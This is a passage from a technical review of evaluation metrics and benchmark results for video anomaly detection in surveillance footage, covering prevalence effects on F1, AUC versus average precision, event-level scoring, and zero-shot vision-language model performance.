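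A threshold that maximizes F1 at one prevalence also works poorly at another. Lipton and colleagues showed that if the scores are true probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest achievable F1. A detector that can reach an F1 of 0.8 on a test set should therefore raise an alarm at a probability of 0.4. On a quiet camera where it can reach only 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.05, and an operator would be sent to check clips that are up to 95% likely to be harmless.

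### Longer clips make events look more common

As the first section showed, longer clips raise the prevalence when a single abnormal frame is enough. An event lasting d seconds touches on average d/c + 1 clips of c seconds, because it usually spills into a partly covered clip at each end. If there is one event in T seconds of video, the prevalence among clips is therefore about

(d + c) / T,

compared with d/T among frames. For a five-second event in a minute of video, this gives 10% with one-second clips, 13% with three-second clips and 25% with ten-second clips. The always-abnormal F1 goes from 0.18 to 0.24 to 0.40.

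The effect on ShanghaiTech can be large because its test set has many short events. Rashvand and colleagues count 121, with an average length of 138 frames. Clips of 24 frames, about a second, could raise the prevalence from 41% to 48%, and clips of 72 frames could raise it to 62%. The F1 from labeling everything abnormal would then rise from 0.58 to 0.65 with the shorter clips and 0.77 with the longer ones. These are upper estimates, since an event that runs to the edge of a video touches fewer clips.

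F1 can therefore rise with clip length only because a larger share of clips is labelled anomalous. Looking at precision and recall separately helps show whether this happened. When Yao and colleagues lengthened ShanghaiTech clips from one second to three, the F1 gain for their best prompt came mostly from recall, which higher prevalence alone does not raise.

The number of false alarms at a given false-positive rate also depends on clip length. A rate of 1% gives up to 864 false alarms a day with one-second clips and up to 86 with ten-second clips.

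### AUC and average precision on rare events

AUC does not depend on prevalence, because the true-positive rate uses only abnormal items and the false-positive rate uses only normal ones. But it averages over every false-positive rate from 0 to 1, which is a drawback for rare events because an operator can tolerate only a small part of that range. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1 gives up to 2,880 false alarms a day from one camera whose video is cut into three-second clips.

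Two invented detectors, A and B, both have an AUC of 0.745, but at f = 0.01 A catches half the abnormal clips and B catches 2%. A's recall then rises in a straight line to 100% at f = 1. B's recall rises in a straight line from 0 to 99% at f = 0.5, and then to 100% at f = 1.

Average precision separates detectors A and B. At a prevalence of 7.5%, A scores 0.48 and B scores 0.14. But average precision depends on prevalence, and random guessing scores roughly the prevalence itself. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the score of A, the better detector, falls to 0.025.

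Tests on real data show the same floor. Liu and colleagues, who had several annotators relabel the main test sets, also ran random scores through them. The AUC was 0.50 on every set, but the average precision was 0.075 on UCF-Crime, where they left out three ambiguous categories, and 0.231 on XD-Violence. LAVAD, the caption-based system, had an AUC of 0.856 on UCF-Crime and 0.854 on XD-Violence, with average precision of 0.336 and 0.620. Its average precision was nearly twice as high on XD-Violence, but that was 2.7 times the random score, compared with 4.5 times on UCF-Crime. Average precision figures from different datasets are not comparable unless the random score for each is also given.

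Many papers recommend average precision over AUC whenever one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this is a mistake. They rewrite both metrics in terms of the same quantity. Take each abnormal item in turn and set the threshold t at its score. Let f(t) be the false-positive rate there and a(t) the share of all items that raise an alarm. Then

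AUC = 1 − average of f(t)

AP = 1 − (1 − p) × average of [f(t) / a(t)].

In the forecourt example, the two abnormal clips give false-positive rates of 0 and 1/8, which average 1/16, so the AUC is 15/16. Average precision first divides the rate of 1/8 by 3/10, because three of the ten clips raise an alarm at that threshold. The average precision is 0.83, as before.

Dividing by a(t) gives the most weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking, because few clips score that high. Swapping a normal clip with the abnormal clip just below it raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises average precision more near the top. The choice between the metrics therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does, rather than on how rare the events are. Average precision suits a guard who can check only the few most suspicious clips, but it is poorly suited to a search for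 a missing child, where the clips that the system nearly dismissed matter most.

McDermott and colleagues also found that average precision favors groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation with one group at 5% prevalence and another at 1%, choosing model changes by average precision improved the ranking in the first group and could worsen it in the second, while choosing by AUC improved both. Their data were not video, but by the same reasoning, a developer who tunes one system by its average precision over all cameras would mostly improve it on the cameras where anomalies are more common.

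### Which frames does AUC compare?

The usual AUC pools the frames of all test videos, so most of its comparisons are between frames from different videos. A detector could get a high AUC by recognising which videos contain a crime, even if it gave every frame of a video the same score and so couldn't show when the crime took place. An operator watching one camera needs the abnormal minute to score higher than the other minutes from that camera.

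Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026), in *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, compared pooled and within-video AUC on UCF-Crime. They kept each detector's scores fixed, computed AUC separately for each video that has both normal and abnormal frames, and averaged over those videos. The AUC of VadCLIP, a weakly supervised detector built on the image-and-text model CLIP, fell from 87.8% pooled to 67.6% within videos. The order of the detectors changed too. DSANet, a refinement of VadCLIP, scored higher than Pi-VAD on pooled AUC (89.4% against 88.0%) but lower on within-video AUC (69.8% against 77.8%).

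Part of the drop may come from disagreement over when events start and end, which affects AUC more within a single video. With labels that combined several annotators' judgments, VadCLIP's within-video AUC rose to 74.8%, still far below its pooled score. Within-video AUC leaves out every wholly normal video, so it can't show whether a detector raises false alarms all day on a camera that records nothing unusual. It is therefore best read alongside pooled AUC.

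Pooled AUC is also less precise than its decimal places imply. UCF-Crime has more than a million test frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the effective sample size is closer to 290, the number of test videos. Abdulaziz and Bondarev drew 290 videos at random with replacement, computed the difference in AUC between two detectors, and repeated this 1,000 times. They counted the detectors as distinguishable only if the middle 95% of the differences excluded zero. Among 15 pairs of detectors that use the same video features (VideoMAEv2), pooled AUC distinguished none and within-video AUC distinguished five. No pair that differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points passed the test, although recent papers claim progress based on differences of that size.

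### Giving credit for an early alarm

AUC and average precision don't account for how early a detector flags an event, which matters because a guard can stop a robbery in its first seconds but not in its last. Liu and colleagues designed latency-aware average precision, which keeps precision unchanged but replaces recall with a version that depends on timing and is computed in four steps.

1. Choose a threshold and mark every frame that reaches it.
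2. From the marked frames inside an event, keep only some, more than 16 frames apart, so that one burst of detections doesn't count many times.
3. Score each kept frame by its position in the event, written Δ, which is 0 at the start and 1 at the end. The score is 1 − 1/(1 + exp(−7(2Δ − 1))). It stays above 0.97 for the first quarter of the event, passes 0.5 at the midpoint and is close to 0 by the end.
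4. Average the scores within each event, giving each kept frame half the weight of the one before, and then average over events. An event with no detection scores 0.

(The printed formula would double the weights, but the text describes halving, which fits the purpose.)

Repeating this at every threshold gives a curve of precision against the new recall, and the metric is the area under it. For an event of 300 frames, a detector that marks only the first half and one that marks only the second half both have an ordinary frame recall of 0.50, but the time-weighted recall is 0.99 for the first and 0.36 for the second.

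Liu and colleagues tested the new metric by rearranging VadCLIP's scores inside the abnormal segments of UCF-Crime. They put the highest scores first to imitate an early detector, and last to imitate a late one. Average precision was 0.486 in every case, because rearranging the scores left the abnormal frames with the same set of scores overall. The new metric gave 0.783 for the early arrangement, 0.740 for the original and 0.675 for the late one.

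The metric assumes one event per video, so it can't be used on XD-Violence. It measures delay as a fraction of the event, so an alarm a minute into a ten-minute fire gets the same credit as one a second into a ten-second assault. It also depends on when the event ends, which annotators agree on less than when it begins. Its value still depends on prevalence because it includes precision. Random scores got 0.129 on UCF-Crime and 0.267 on MSAD.

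### Counting incidents and places

Operators respond to incidents, so Rashvand and colleagues score whole events. They join consecutive flagged frames into one predicted event and measure its temporal overlap with the labelled event, which is the time the two share divided by the total time they cover. If a struggle runs from second 10 to second 16 and the alarm from second 12 to second 20, they share 4 seconds out of 10, so the overlap is 0.4. The prediction is correct if the required overlap is 0.3 but wrong if it is 0.5. They then calculate precision, recall and F1 from event counts.

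This count shows when a detector flickers. A detector that drops out 19 times during one robbery may classify nearly every frame correctly and still send 20 alerts. The count also shows false alarms that a frame count misses. On NWPU Campus, the three pose-based detectors had AUCs between 0.62 and 0.64, but fewer than 10% of their predicted events overlapped a real one by at least 0.2. Smoothing the scores and deleting very short detections raised this share to at most 11%.

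A high overlap requirement can be too strict for live alerts. If an alarm sounds three seconds into a 30-second assault and stops three seconds later, the overlap is 0.1. The guard was warned, but the metric records both a missed event and a false alarm. Lower overlap thresholds are closer to what a control room needs, while higher ones suit searches through recorded video, where start and end times matter. Event counts are also sensitive to labelling errors. Rashvand and colleagues had to remove labelled events only a few frames long from ShanghaiTech, which would hardly affect a frame count but would each count as one missed incident.

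Other metrics check whether the detector reacted to the right part of the picture. The older pixel-level criterion accepts a frame if the detector marks at least 40% of the abnormal pixels. Ramachandra and Jones point out a loophole. A detector that marks the whole picture whenever it marks anything passes the test with no sense of place. Their event count, described in the first section, needs an overlap of only 0.1 with the labelled box, because boxes are loose and shadows enlarge detections. It gives a track-based rate, the share of events found. A region-based rate gives the share of abnormal regions found over all frames instead. Both are plotted against

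false regions per frame = number of false regions / number of frames.

*Video Anomaly Detection with Contours* (2025) still reports the region-based and track-based detection criteria alongside frame-level AUC. Each is usually summarized as the average detection rate between 0 and 1 false regions per frame. At Street Scene's 15 frames a second, one false region per frame is 54,000 an hour. A single flag waving in the wind could account for many of these, but the range includes rates far too high for an operator to use.

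### False alarms per hour, and the case for keeping F1

A more direct measure is the number of separate false alerts per hour at the recall the site needs, for example 80% of incidents. Adding quiet footage of the same kind barely changes this number, and a security manager can compare it with the number of staff on duty. For clips, it is f times the number of clips per hour.

Published event scores sometimes allow a rough estimate of how often a detector raises false alarms. SPARTA, the pose-based detector with the highest AUC on NWPU Campus, found 62% of that dataset's 137 events with a precision of 10%. That is 85 correct alerts and about 767 false ones in 384,059 frames. At 25 frames a second, the footage lasts a little over four hours, so SPARTA raised about 180 false alarms an hour.

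F1 is still useful because it scores the decision an operator would receive. Yao and colleagues favour it because a live system must either raise an alarm or stay silent, and AUC can be computed without that decision. F1 also suits vision-language models that return only a word.

Lipton and colleagues consider separate precision and recall figures more informative than F1 alone. With the prevalence added, a reader can recover the false-positive rate:

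f = pR(1 − P) / (P(1 − p)),

where P is the precision. Suppose a paper reports a precision of 80% and a recall of 50% on a test set in which 40% of the clips are abnormal. The F1 is 0.62, and f works out at 8.3%. On a camera with a prevalence of 0.1%, the same system would have a precision of 0.6% and an F1 of 0.01, and with three-second clips it would raise about 2,400 false alarms a day.

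## How well do general models do without training for the task?

Yao and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to classify surveillance clips as normal or anomalous. It rarely flagged an anomaly, a tendency they call a "conservative bias". Some researchers have found the same bias in other models, and some have found the opposite.

### Gemini on short clips

Yao and colleagues cut the test videos of ShanghaiTech and CHAD into clips of one, two or three seconds. They wrote one prompt themselves and had versions of ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 write twelve more, in short, medium and long forms with the same meaning. They ran each of the 13 prompts with and without the list of abnormal events, such as fighting and theft, from the dataset's paper. The models that wrote the prompts were new, but the model that judged every clip was a small, cheap one from 2025 that Google has since replaced.

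With the plain prompts, recall was below 10% in 37 of 39 runs on ShanghaiTech and in 29 of 39 on CHAD. Precision was between 82% and 100%, though the perfect scores were often based on very few alarms. One prompt had a precision of 100% and a recall of 0.69% on three-second ShanghaiTech clips, which amounts to one or two correct alarms.

The table gives the best plain prompt and the best prompt with a class list for each dataset, each in both versions.

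| Test set and clip length | Prompt | Class list | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech, 3 s | Short, by Gemini 3 Pro | No | 82% | 18% | 0.29 |
| | | Yes | 81% | 48% | 0.60 |
| ShanghaiTech, 3 s | Medium, by ChatGPT 5.2 Instant | No | 100% | 4% | 0.09 |
| | | Yes | 81% | 53% | 0.64 |
| CHAD, 1 s | Short, by Gemini 3 Pro | No | 93% | 16% | 0.27 |
| | | Yes | 86% | 26% | 0.40 |
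| CHAD, 2 s | Long, by Gemini 3 Pro | No | 93% | 2% | 0.04 |
| | | Yes | 90% | 34% | 0.48 |

Yao and colleagues report that the class list raised peak F1 on ShanghaiTech from 0.09 to 0.64, but those scores come from a single prompt without and with the list. The best plain prompt scored 0.29, so the gain over it was 0.35, which is still large.

### What the class list gives away

The list names the kinds of event in the test set, but the operator of a real camera has no such list. A campus manager can write down that cycling is forbidden but can't list every event that might matter next year.

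Some of what the list adds, though, is only a definition of "abnormal". ShanghaiTech counts cyclists on a walkway as abnormal, while the best plain prompts describe abnormal behaviour as unsafe, unusual or unexpected in the real world. Someone who watched a cyclist pass for one second could reasonably answer "normal" under that description. Low recall on such clips may therefore reflect a different definition of "abnormal" more than a bias towards answering "normal". The average gains across the 13 prompts fit this explanation, since the class list added about 0.34 to F1 on ShanghaiTech and about 0.17 on CHAD, where the actors perform fights and thefts that a plain prompt already covers.

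Yao and colleagues conclude that the model can see the anomalies but lacks "intent". That explains its results on ShanghaiTech better than those on CHAD, where it caught at most 34% of the abnormal clips even when the prompt listed the classes to look for.

### The score for always answering "abnormal"

Yao and colleagues don't report how many of their clips are abnormal, but their ShanghaiTech results allow an estimate. Their best result on three-second clips, 53.33% recall and 81.16% precision, exactly matches 168 correct alarms out of 207 if 315 clips are abnormal. The same reasoning gives about 448 abnormal clips at two seconds and 810 at one second. A few of the other runs don't fit these totals, so they probably covered fewer clips. The total number of clips follows from the length of the test set, about 40,700 frames at 24 frames a second.

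| Clip length | Abnormal share of clips | F1 of always answering "abnormal" | Best F1, plain prompt | Best F1, class list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 48% | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 2 s | 53% | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| 3 s | 56% | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.64 |

These shares are slightly low, because the researchers dropped leftover frames at the end of each video. Even so, the headline F1 of 0.64 is lower than the 0.72 scored by a system that ignores the video. On CHAD, where flagging everything scores at least 0.64, Gemini's best F1 was 0.48.

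The model can still partly tell abnormal clips from normal ones. With its best prompt, it flagged 53% of the abnormal three-second clips and about 16% of the normal ones (39 of roughly 250), while a system that flags everything flags 100% of both. F1 hides this difference because extra alarms can raise the score when half the clips are abnormal. But 16% is a very high false-positive rate for an operator. If quiet footage drew false alarms as often, one camera would produce about 4,500 a day. Even the best plain prompt, with 12 false alarms on the same clips, would produce about 1,400 a day, so a model that seems too cautious on this test set could still raise far too many false alarms for a control room.

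### Prompt wording and clip length

The 0.64 is also the highest test score among 78 combinations of prompt, class list and clip length tried on ShanghaiTech. The same prompt with the class list scored only 0.20 on CHAD at the same clip length. A prompt that an operator chooses using one site's footage may therefore work poorly at another.

Longer prompts did not consistently improve results. On ShanghaiTech, given the class list and three-second clips, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant scored 0.57 with the short prompt, 0.64 with the medium one and 0.16 with the long one. Yao and colleagues suggest that excess detail distracts the model, but on CHAD a long prompt gave the highest F1.

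Lengthening clips from one to three seconds raised F1 on ShanghaiTech for every prompt with a class list. On CHAD it lowered F1 for ten of the 13, and the F1 of Yao and colleagues' own prompt fell from 0.23 to 0.12. They think the added seconds may bring redundant material that obscures the event. Longer clips also make a larger share of the test abnormal, which tends to raise F1, so the drop on CHAD is worse than it looks.

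### The same lean in Qwen2.5-VL

Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models*, call the tendency to judge footage normal a "normality bias" and try to correct it. In their system, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers questions about a video, while one language model writes the questions and another decides which topics to pursue. After this open-ended questioning, the system asks the vision-language model a fixed set of crime-focused questions before reaching a verdict. On UCF-Crime, F1 rose from 40.3% for the plain model to 52.1%.

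Domingos and colleagues also argue that ordinary step-by-step reasoning makes the bias worse because the steps focus on the harmless parts of the scene, but their detection scores don't support this. All four general reasoning methods they tested beat the plain model, with F1 between 41.6% and 51.7%, and the best came within half a point of the new system. Reasoning did hurt in naming the type of crime, where the plain model scored 48.3% and the four methods scored between 27.4% and 35.6%. The paper reports F1 without precision or recall, so its results don't show how often the model answered "normal". If they used the standard UCF-Crime test set of 140 abnormal and 150 normal videos, flagging every video would give an F1 of 65%.

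Video quality may matter more than the reasoning method. The plain model's F1 was 78.9% on sharper videos that Domingos and colleagues collected, nearly double its F1 on UCF-Crime. But the two sets contain different videos, and the share of abnormal videos in the sharper set is unknown, so some of the difference may have other causes.

Zou, Tian and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence of the lean in *Unlocking Vision-Language Models for Video Anomaly Detection via Fine-Grained Prompting*. They compared the vague question "Is there any anomaly event?" with questions about visible actions. A vision-language model wrote 42 questions, several for each UCF-Crime category, then grouped and condensed them into six, such as whether people are attacking or restraining each other and whether vehicles are colliding. Replacing the vague question with these six raised the AUC of Qwen2.5-VL-7B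 on UCF-Crime from 74.5% to 89.8%. Two other models gained 11 and 12 points.

This AUC appears to be a different measure from the frame-level AUC that most papers report. If a system gives one yes/no verdict per video, then

AUC = ½ × (share of abnormal videos flagged + share of normal videos passed).

If a model flags 119 of the 140 abnormal test videos and passes 142 of the 150 normal ones, the average of its accuracy on the two groups is 89.83%, exactly the published AUC. This formula also fits the other seven pairs of AUC and crime accuracy in the same experiment, so it is safer to read the 89.8% as video-level accuracy than to rank it against frame-level results. The same formula can be used to calculate the number of false alarms, which Zou and colleagues don't list.

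| Questions in the prompt | Abnormal videos flagged | Normal videos flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, condensed | 61% | 4% | 78.7% |
| 6, condensed | 85% | 5% | 89.8% |
| 12, condensed | 71% | 4% | 83.4% |
| 6, picked at random from the 42 | 65% | 3% | 80.8% |

The wording of the questions affected how many crimes the model detected but had little effect on its false alarms. Lowering the detection threshold would normally raise both, so better questions seem to help the model recognise events as well as make it more likely to answer yes. Putting all 42 questions in the prompt lowered AUC to 67.2%, worse than with the single vague question. Zou and colleagues suspect that long prompts make the model hallucinate, but they did not test that.

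The six questions still contain information about the test set. One asks about "law enforcement", which counts as an anomaly because UCF-Crime has a category for arrests. Zou and colleagues checked how much this matters by writing questions from seven of the 13 categories and testing on the other six. The model flagged 61% of the videos in those six categories, compared with 31% when given a vague question. This is good evidence that the questions work for related crimes, but weaker evidence about unforeseen events, because the seven categories were chosen to represent each cluster of similar ones, so left-out categories like shoplifting have a close relative among them (stealing).

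### Models that say "yes" too often

Domingos and colleagues and Zou and colleagues both relied mainly on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so their agreement is less general than it seems. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) asked four models of about seven billion parameters the same questions and got very different answers. They took one frame per second from the 950 crime videos of UCF-Crime and used three wordings to ask about the crime in each video's label. The direct wording for a fight was "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" InstructBLIP answered yes on 83% of frames and Qwen2.5-VL on 16%.

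Many frames of a crime video show no crime, so a high rate of yes answers does not show whether a model is accurate. To check, Cavasin and colleagues labelled 5,909 frames from 65 videos by hand and found the named activity visible in 2,342 of them. They also asked the models about all 13 crimes on 50 normal videos. The F1 column below is calculated from their published rates.

| Model | "Yes" on crime videos | Recall, labelled frames | False-positive rate, labelled frames | F1, labelled frames | "Yes" on normal videos |
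|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 83% | 95% | 82% | 0.59 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 62% | 78% | 55% | 0.60 | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 27% | 41% | 18% | 0.49 | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 16% | 25% | 6% | 0.38 | 0.07% |

Always answering yes would give an F1 of 0.57 on the labelled frames, so F1 favours models that say yes often. The two models that do so most have the highest F1, and Qwen2.5-VL has the lowest. The order changes under balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positive frames flagged and the share of negative frames passed. DeepSeek-VL and LLaVA-1.5 score about 62%, Qwen2.5-VL 59% and InstructBLIP 56%, where 50% is chance. Three of the models are about equally good at telling positive frames from negative ones and differ mainly in how readily they say yes.

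An operator would notice this difference on ordinary footage. At one frame per second, Qwen2.5-VL's false-positive rate of 0.07% means about 60 false alarms a day for each type of crime it checks for, and InstructBLIP's 42% means about 36,000. The false-positive rates are higher on the labelled frames from crime videos, perhaps because frames just before or after a crime resemble the crime itself. The wording of the question also affected the results. When it asked whether the frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" the crime, LLaVA-1.5 answered "uncertain" on 80% of the labelled frames, which the system treats as no alarm.

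Smaller models differ just as much. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) gives zero-shot results on UCF-Crime for three models of two to four billion parameters. The published scores imply a test set of 140 abnormal and 112 normal clips, on which flagging every clip would give an F1 of 0.71. One model caught 98% of the abnormal clips but also flagged 69% of the normal ones, for an F1 of 0.77. Another caught 11% with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.19. The best caught 75% and flagged 12.5% of the normal clips, for an F1 of 0.81. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut that model's recall from 75% to 10%.

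### Examples in the prompt and privacy filters

Examples can also push a model the other way. Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, asked four small models to describe windows of UCF-Crime video in a sentence or two. A separate text classifier then picked the category that best followed from the description. They tried an open request, a guided prompt that listed the categories, and the guided prompt with four example images. The table gives the percentage of windows in normal videos that the system classified as a crime.

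| Model | Open prompt | Guided prompt | Guided prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (4B) | 11% | 22% | 69% |
| NVILA-8B | 7% | 5% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11% | 11% | 9% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 81% | 20% | 5% |

All four example images showed crimes or accidents, which may explain why Gemma-3 began to report crimes far too often, but VideoLLaMA3 began to report fewer. VideoLLaMA3's 81% with the open prompt may reflect the text classifier as much as the vision-language model, which only had to describe the scene. Benschop and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small differences in the table could be chance.

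They also tested whether the models still work when a filter hides people's identities, which privacy rules may require. On RWF-2000, a set of real videos labelled as fights or normal, the four models were 82% to 86% accurate without a filter. Blurring faces lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points and raised the false alarm rate of all four models by 2 to 10.5 points. Replacing whole bodies with computer-generated ones lowered accuracy by 4 to 11 points. The generator draws the same person slightly differently from frame to frame, which makes movement look inconsistent. With this filter, three models raised more false alarms and VideoLLaMA3 raised fewer. A privacy filter can change how readily a model reports a fight, so an operator would have to recheck false alarms after adding one.

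### Is the model blind or only cautious?

A cautious model may rank abnormal clips correctly and only need a lower threshold, but lowering the threshold won't fix a model that doesn't recognise the event. Song and Lee tested this by taking only the inputs to which a model had answered "no" and ranking them by the probability the model had given to "yes". Abnormal inputs still tended to rank higher, with AUCs of 71% to 89% across four models and four datasets, two of them video. Some missed anomalies therefore result from a threshold that is too high, at least in open models that expose their probabilities.

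General models also have trouble recognizing events, and a lower threshold helps little with that. *FineVAU* (2026), a benchmark for detailed descriptions of anomaly videos, found that models not trained for the task correctly described an average of only 12.2% of the annotated events. They did worse on abnormal events than on normal ones, even within the same videos. They also often got the details of objects wrong, which the benchmark's developers attribute to training on clear, uncluttered video, whereas most anomaly videos are low-quality.

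### Models released in 2026

Most of these results come from models that are at least a year old, but newer open models do not clearly do better without training. *RoMod* (2026) tests Qwen3.6-35B, Gemma 4 26B and the slightly older Qwen3-VL-30B zero-shot, taking scores from the models' probabilities. On XD-Violence, average precision was 71.4% for Qwen3.6, 71.1% for Gemma 4 and 76.7% for Qwen3-VL, where chance is 24.2%. The best AUC on UCF-Crime was 75.0%, about ten points below the average that Song and Lee got from models a quarter of the size. The two studies used different prompts and frames, and those choices seem to matter more than model size or release date.

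On the animated videos of UBnormal, the three models' AUCs were only 57% to 59%. The RoMod paper attributes this to the unrealistic images. Animation can't be the whole explanation, since Huang and colleagues got 72.9% on the same dataset with Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, without training it for the task.

Tests of 2026 commercial models on surveillance footage are harder to compare because the task often differs. In *Thinking with Cameras*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 surveillance videos and asked which of ten kinds of event each one showed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right on 59.3%, GPT-5.6-Luna on 57.6% and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite on 56.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. Qwen3-VL with eight billion parameters got 46.0% without tuning and 75.6% after Zhang and colleagues tuned it on surveillance video. When they showed only the central ninth of each frame, accuracy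 fell to 45.0% for Gemini and 42.4% for GPT-5.6-Luna.

All three commercial models are low-cost versions, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the strongest models from the same companies would do. The models also didn't have to decide whether anything had happened, so the results don't show whether newer commercial models are still biased towards answering "normal", or how often they would raise false alarms on uneventful footage.

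## Do vision-language models beat detectors built for the task?

The best dedicated detectors still score several points higher on the standard tests of crime and violence than systems that use a vision-language model without training it. Tuned vision-language models come close to the detectors. A training-free system can beat a detector on footage from cameras the detector never trained on, but training-free systems score near chance on a street with its own local rules. Most published comparisons mix figures from different test set-ups because researchers seldom rerun each other's systems.

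### Published scores on three test sets

The table below gives frame-level results in percent. "Own" marks figures that researchers measured for their own proposed system. "Copied" marks figures from comparison tables in later papers by Lin and colleagues, by Dai, Li and colleagues (*No Need For Real Anomaly*, 2026), and by Dawoud, Zaheer and colleagues (*MoG-VLM*, 2026). Only the last two rows share a test set-up. They come from *Anomaly-Guided Observation and Two-Level Semantic Feedback for Training-Free Video Anomaly Analysis*, in which Park, Kim and Kim (2026) reran Lin and colleagues' system and then added their own steps to it.

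| System | Year | Kind | UCF-Crime AUC | XD-Violence AP | ShanghaiTech AUC | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULDE | 2024 | Dedicated, normal-only | 78.5 | – | 86.7 | Copied |
| VadCLIP | 2024 | Dedicated, weakly supervised | 88.0 | 84.5 | – | Copied |
| Pi-VAD | 2025 | Dedicated, weakly supervised | 90.3 | 85.4 | – | Copied |
| Yu Wang and colleagues' detector | By 2026 | Dedicated, weakly supervised | 89.8 | 88.5 (printed as AUC) | 98.1 | Copied |
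| Holmes-VAU | 2024 | Tuned vision-language model | 89.0 | 87.7 | – | Copied |
| Huang and colleagues' repaired Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 | Tuned vision-language model | 87.0 | 83.0 | – | Own |
| LAVIDA, by Dai and colleagues | 2026 | Trained on other kinds of data | 82.2 | 90.6 | 85.3 | Own |
| VERA | 2024 | Learned questions, fixed weights | 86.6 | 70.5 | – | Copied |
| AnomalyRuler | 2024 | Rules from a few normal frames | – | – | 85.2 | Copied |
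| LAVAD | 2024 | Training-free | 80.3 | 62.0 | – | Copied |
| EventVAD | 2025 | Training-free | 82.0 | 64.0 | – | Copied |
| MoG-VLM, by Dawoud and colleagues | 2026 | Training-free | 84.3 | – | 79.0 | Own |
| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | Training-free | 84.4 | 68.1 | – | Shared set-up |
| Park and colleagues | 2026 | Training-free | 86.3 | 72.6 | – | Shared set-up |

Training-free systems gained six points on UCF-Crime between 2024 and October 2026 but remain four points behind Pi-VAD. The gap on XD-Violence is about 13 points of average precision. On ShanghaiTech, the 98.1% and 79.0% scores almost certainly come from different test videos, because weak supervision needs the rearranged split described in the first section. MULDE is a fairer comparison there, but Dawoud and colleagues list its score as 86.7% and Dai and colleagues list it as 81.3%, perhaps for two versions of the detector.

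Copying numbers also introduces mistakes. Lin and colleagues give Holmes-VAU 88.96% on UCF-Crime and 87.68% on XD-Violence, while Dai and colleagues reverse the two numbers. For VERA's average precision on XD-Violence, the two papers give 70.5% and 56.3%.

A more serious problem is confusion over which metric is being reported. Papers on weakly supervised detectors usually report AUC on UCF-Crime and average precision on XD-Violence, as *Adaptive Multi-Granularity Temporal Modeling for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) does. Dawoud and colleagues label such detectors' XD-Violence scores as AUC and conclude that their own AUC of 91.9% beats every supervised method they know of. If those scores are average precision, as seems likely, the comparison means little, because the two metrics can differ widely. Park and colleagues' system, for example, has an AUC of 91.7% and an average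 precision of 72.6% on the same videos.

*Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 92.9% on UCF-Crime for a training-free system, above all eight trained detectors in its table. But that AUC is for ranking whole videos, while several of the detectors' scores, such as MGFN's 87.0%, are frame-level results. Ranking whole videos seems to be easier, since asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B a single question about 256 frames of each video already scored 88.4%.

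### What the newer training-free systems add

Lin and colleagues get most of their gain from scoring uncertain videos a second time. A vision-language model captions each clip and a language model scores the captions. The system then finds the stretch with the highest average score and asks the vision-language model to list the suspicious activities in it. If that average lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the language model scores the whole video again with the list in its prompt. On UCF-Crime, AUC was 80.4% with one round of scoring and 84.3% with the selective second round. Using the list on every video lowered AUC to 77.4%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to overthinking.

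Park and colleagues start from those scores and have a vision-language model describe the suspected event from 16 selected frames. Depending on the description, the system lowers all the scores in the video, leaves them alone, or raises the peaks and shrinks the rest. A second step raises scores in particular windows only if another model finds direct evidence of something abnormal there. On UCF-Crime, the first step raised AUC from 84.36% to 86.23%. The second added 0.02 points of AUC but raised average precision from 37.6% to 38.4%.

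The scores still separate abnormal from normal moments within one video poorly. In the UCF-Crime test videos that contain both, abnormal stretches average 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 and normal stretches average 0.24. Park and colleagues widened this difference from 0.078 to 0.092. An operator watching one camera would see a modest rise in the score during a crime.

Smoothing, which averages the finished scores over neighbouring moments, raised MoG-VLM's AUC on UCF-Crime from 78.0% to 84.3%. The only larger gain on that dataset, 7.9 points, came from combining scores for single frames with scores for short clips. Dawoud and colleagues call the result a new state of the art because Lin and colleagues had published 84.28%, but a lead of 0.02 points on 290 videos is far too small to show that one system is better.

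Results also vary by crime, so the overall score is a poor guide to how well a system detects shoplifting. MoG-VLM's AUC is 94.8% for assault but 59.8% for shoplifting, which is brief and involves little movement. Kim and colleagues' system caught nine of the 21 shoplifting videos, even when an alarm from any one of its three branches counted as a detection.

### A zero-shot system trained on other data

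Dai and colleagues' system, LAVIDA, is zero-shot, but they do train it on segmentation datasets, in which annotators have outlined objects and described them in words. During training, the model receives a clip and a list of categories. The clip counts as abnormal if the list includes the object in the clip, and as normal if all the categories come from other clips. The model therefore learns to look for whatever is on the list and never trains on an anomaly dataset.

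This gave an AUC of 82.18% on UCF-Crime, 85.28% on ShanghaiTech and 76.45% on UBnormal, and an average precision of 90.62% on XD-Violence. At test time, however, the list contains the anomaly types to look for, which is the same kind of help that raised Gemini's scores in the previous section.

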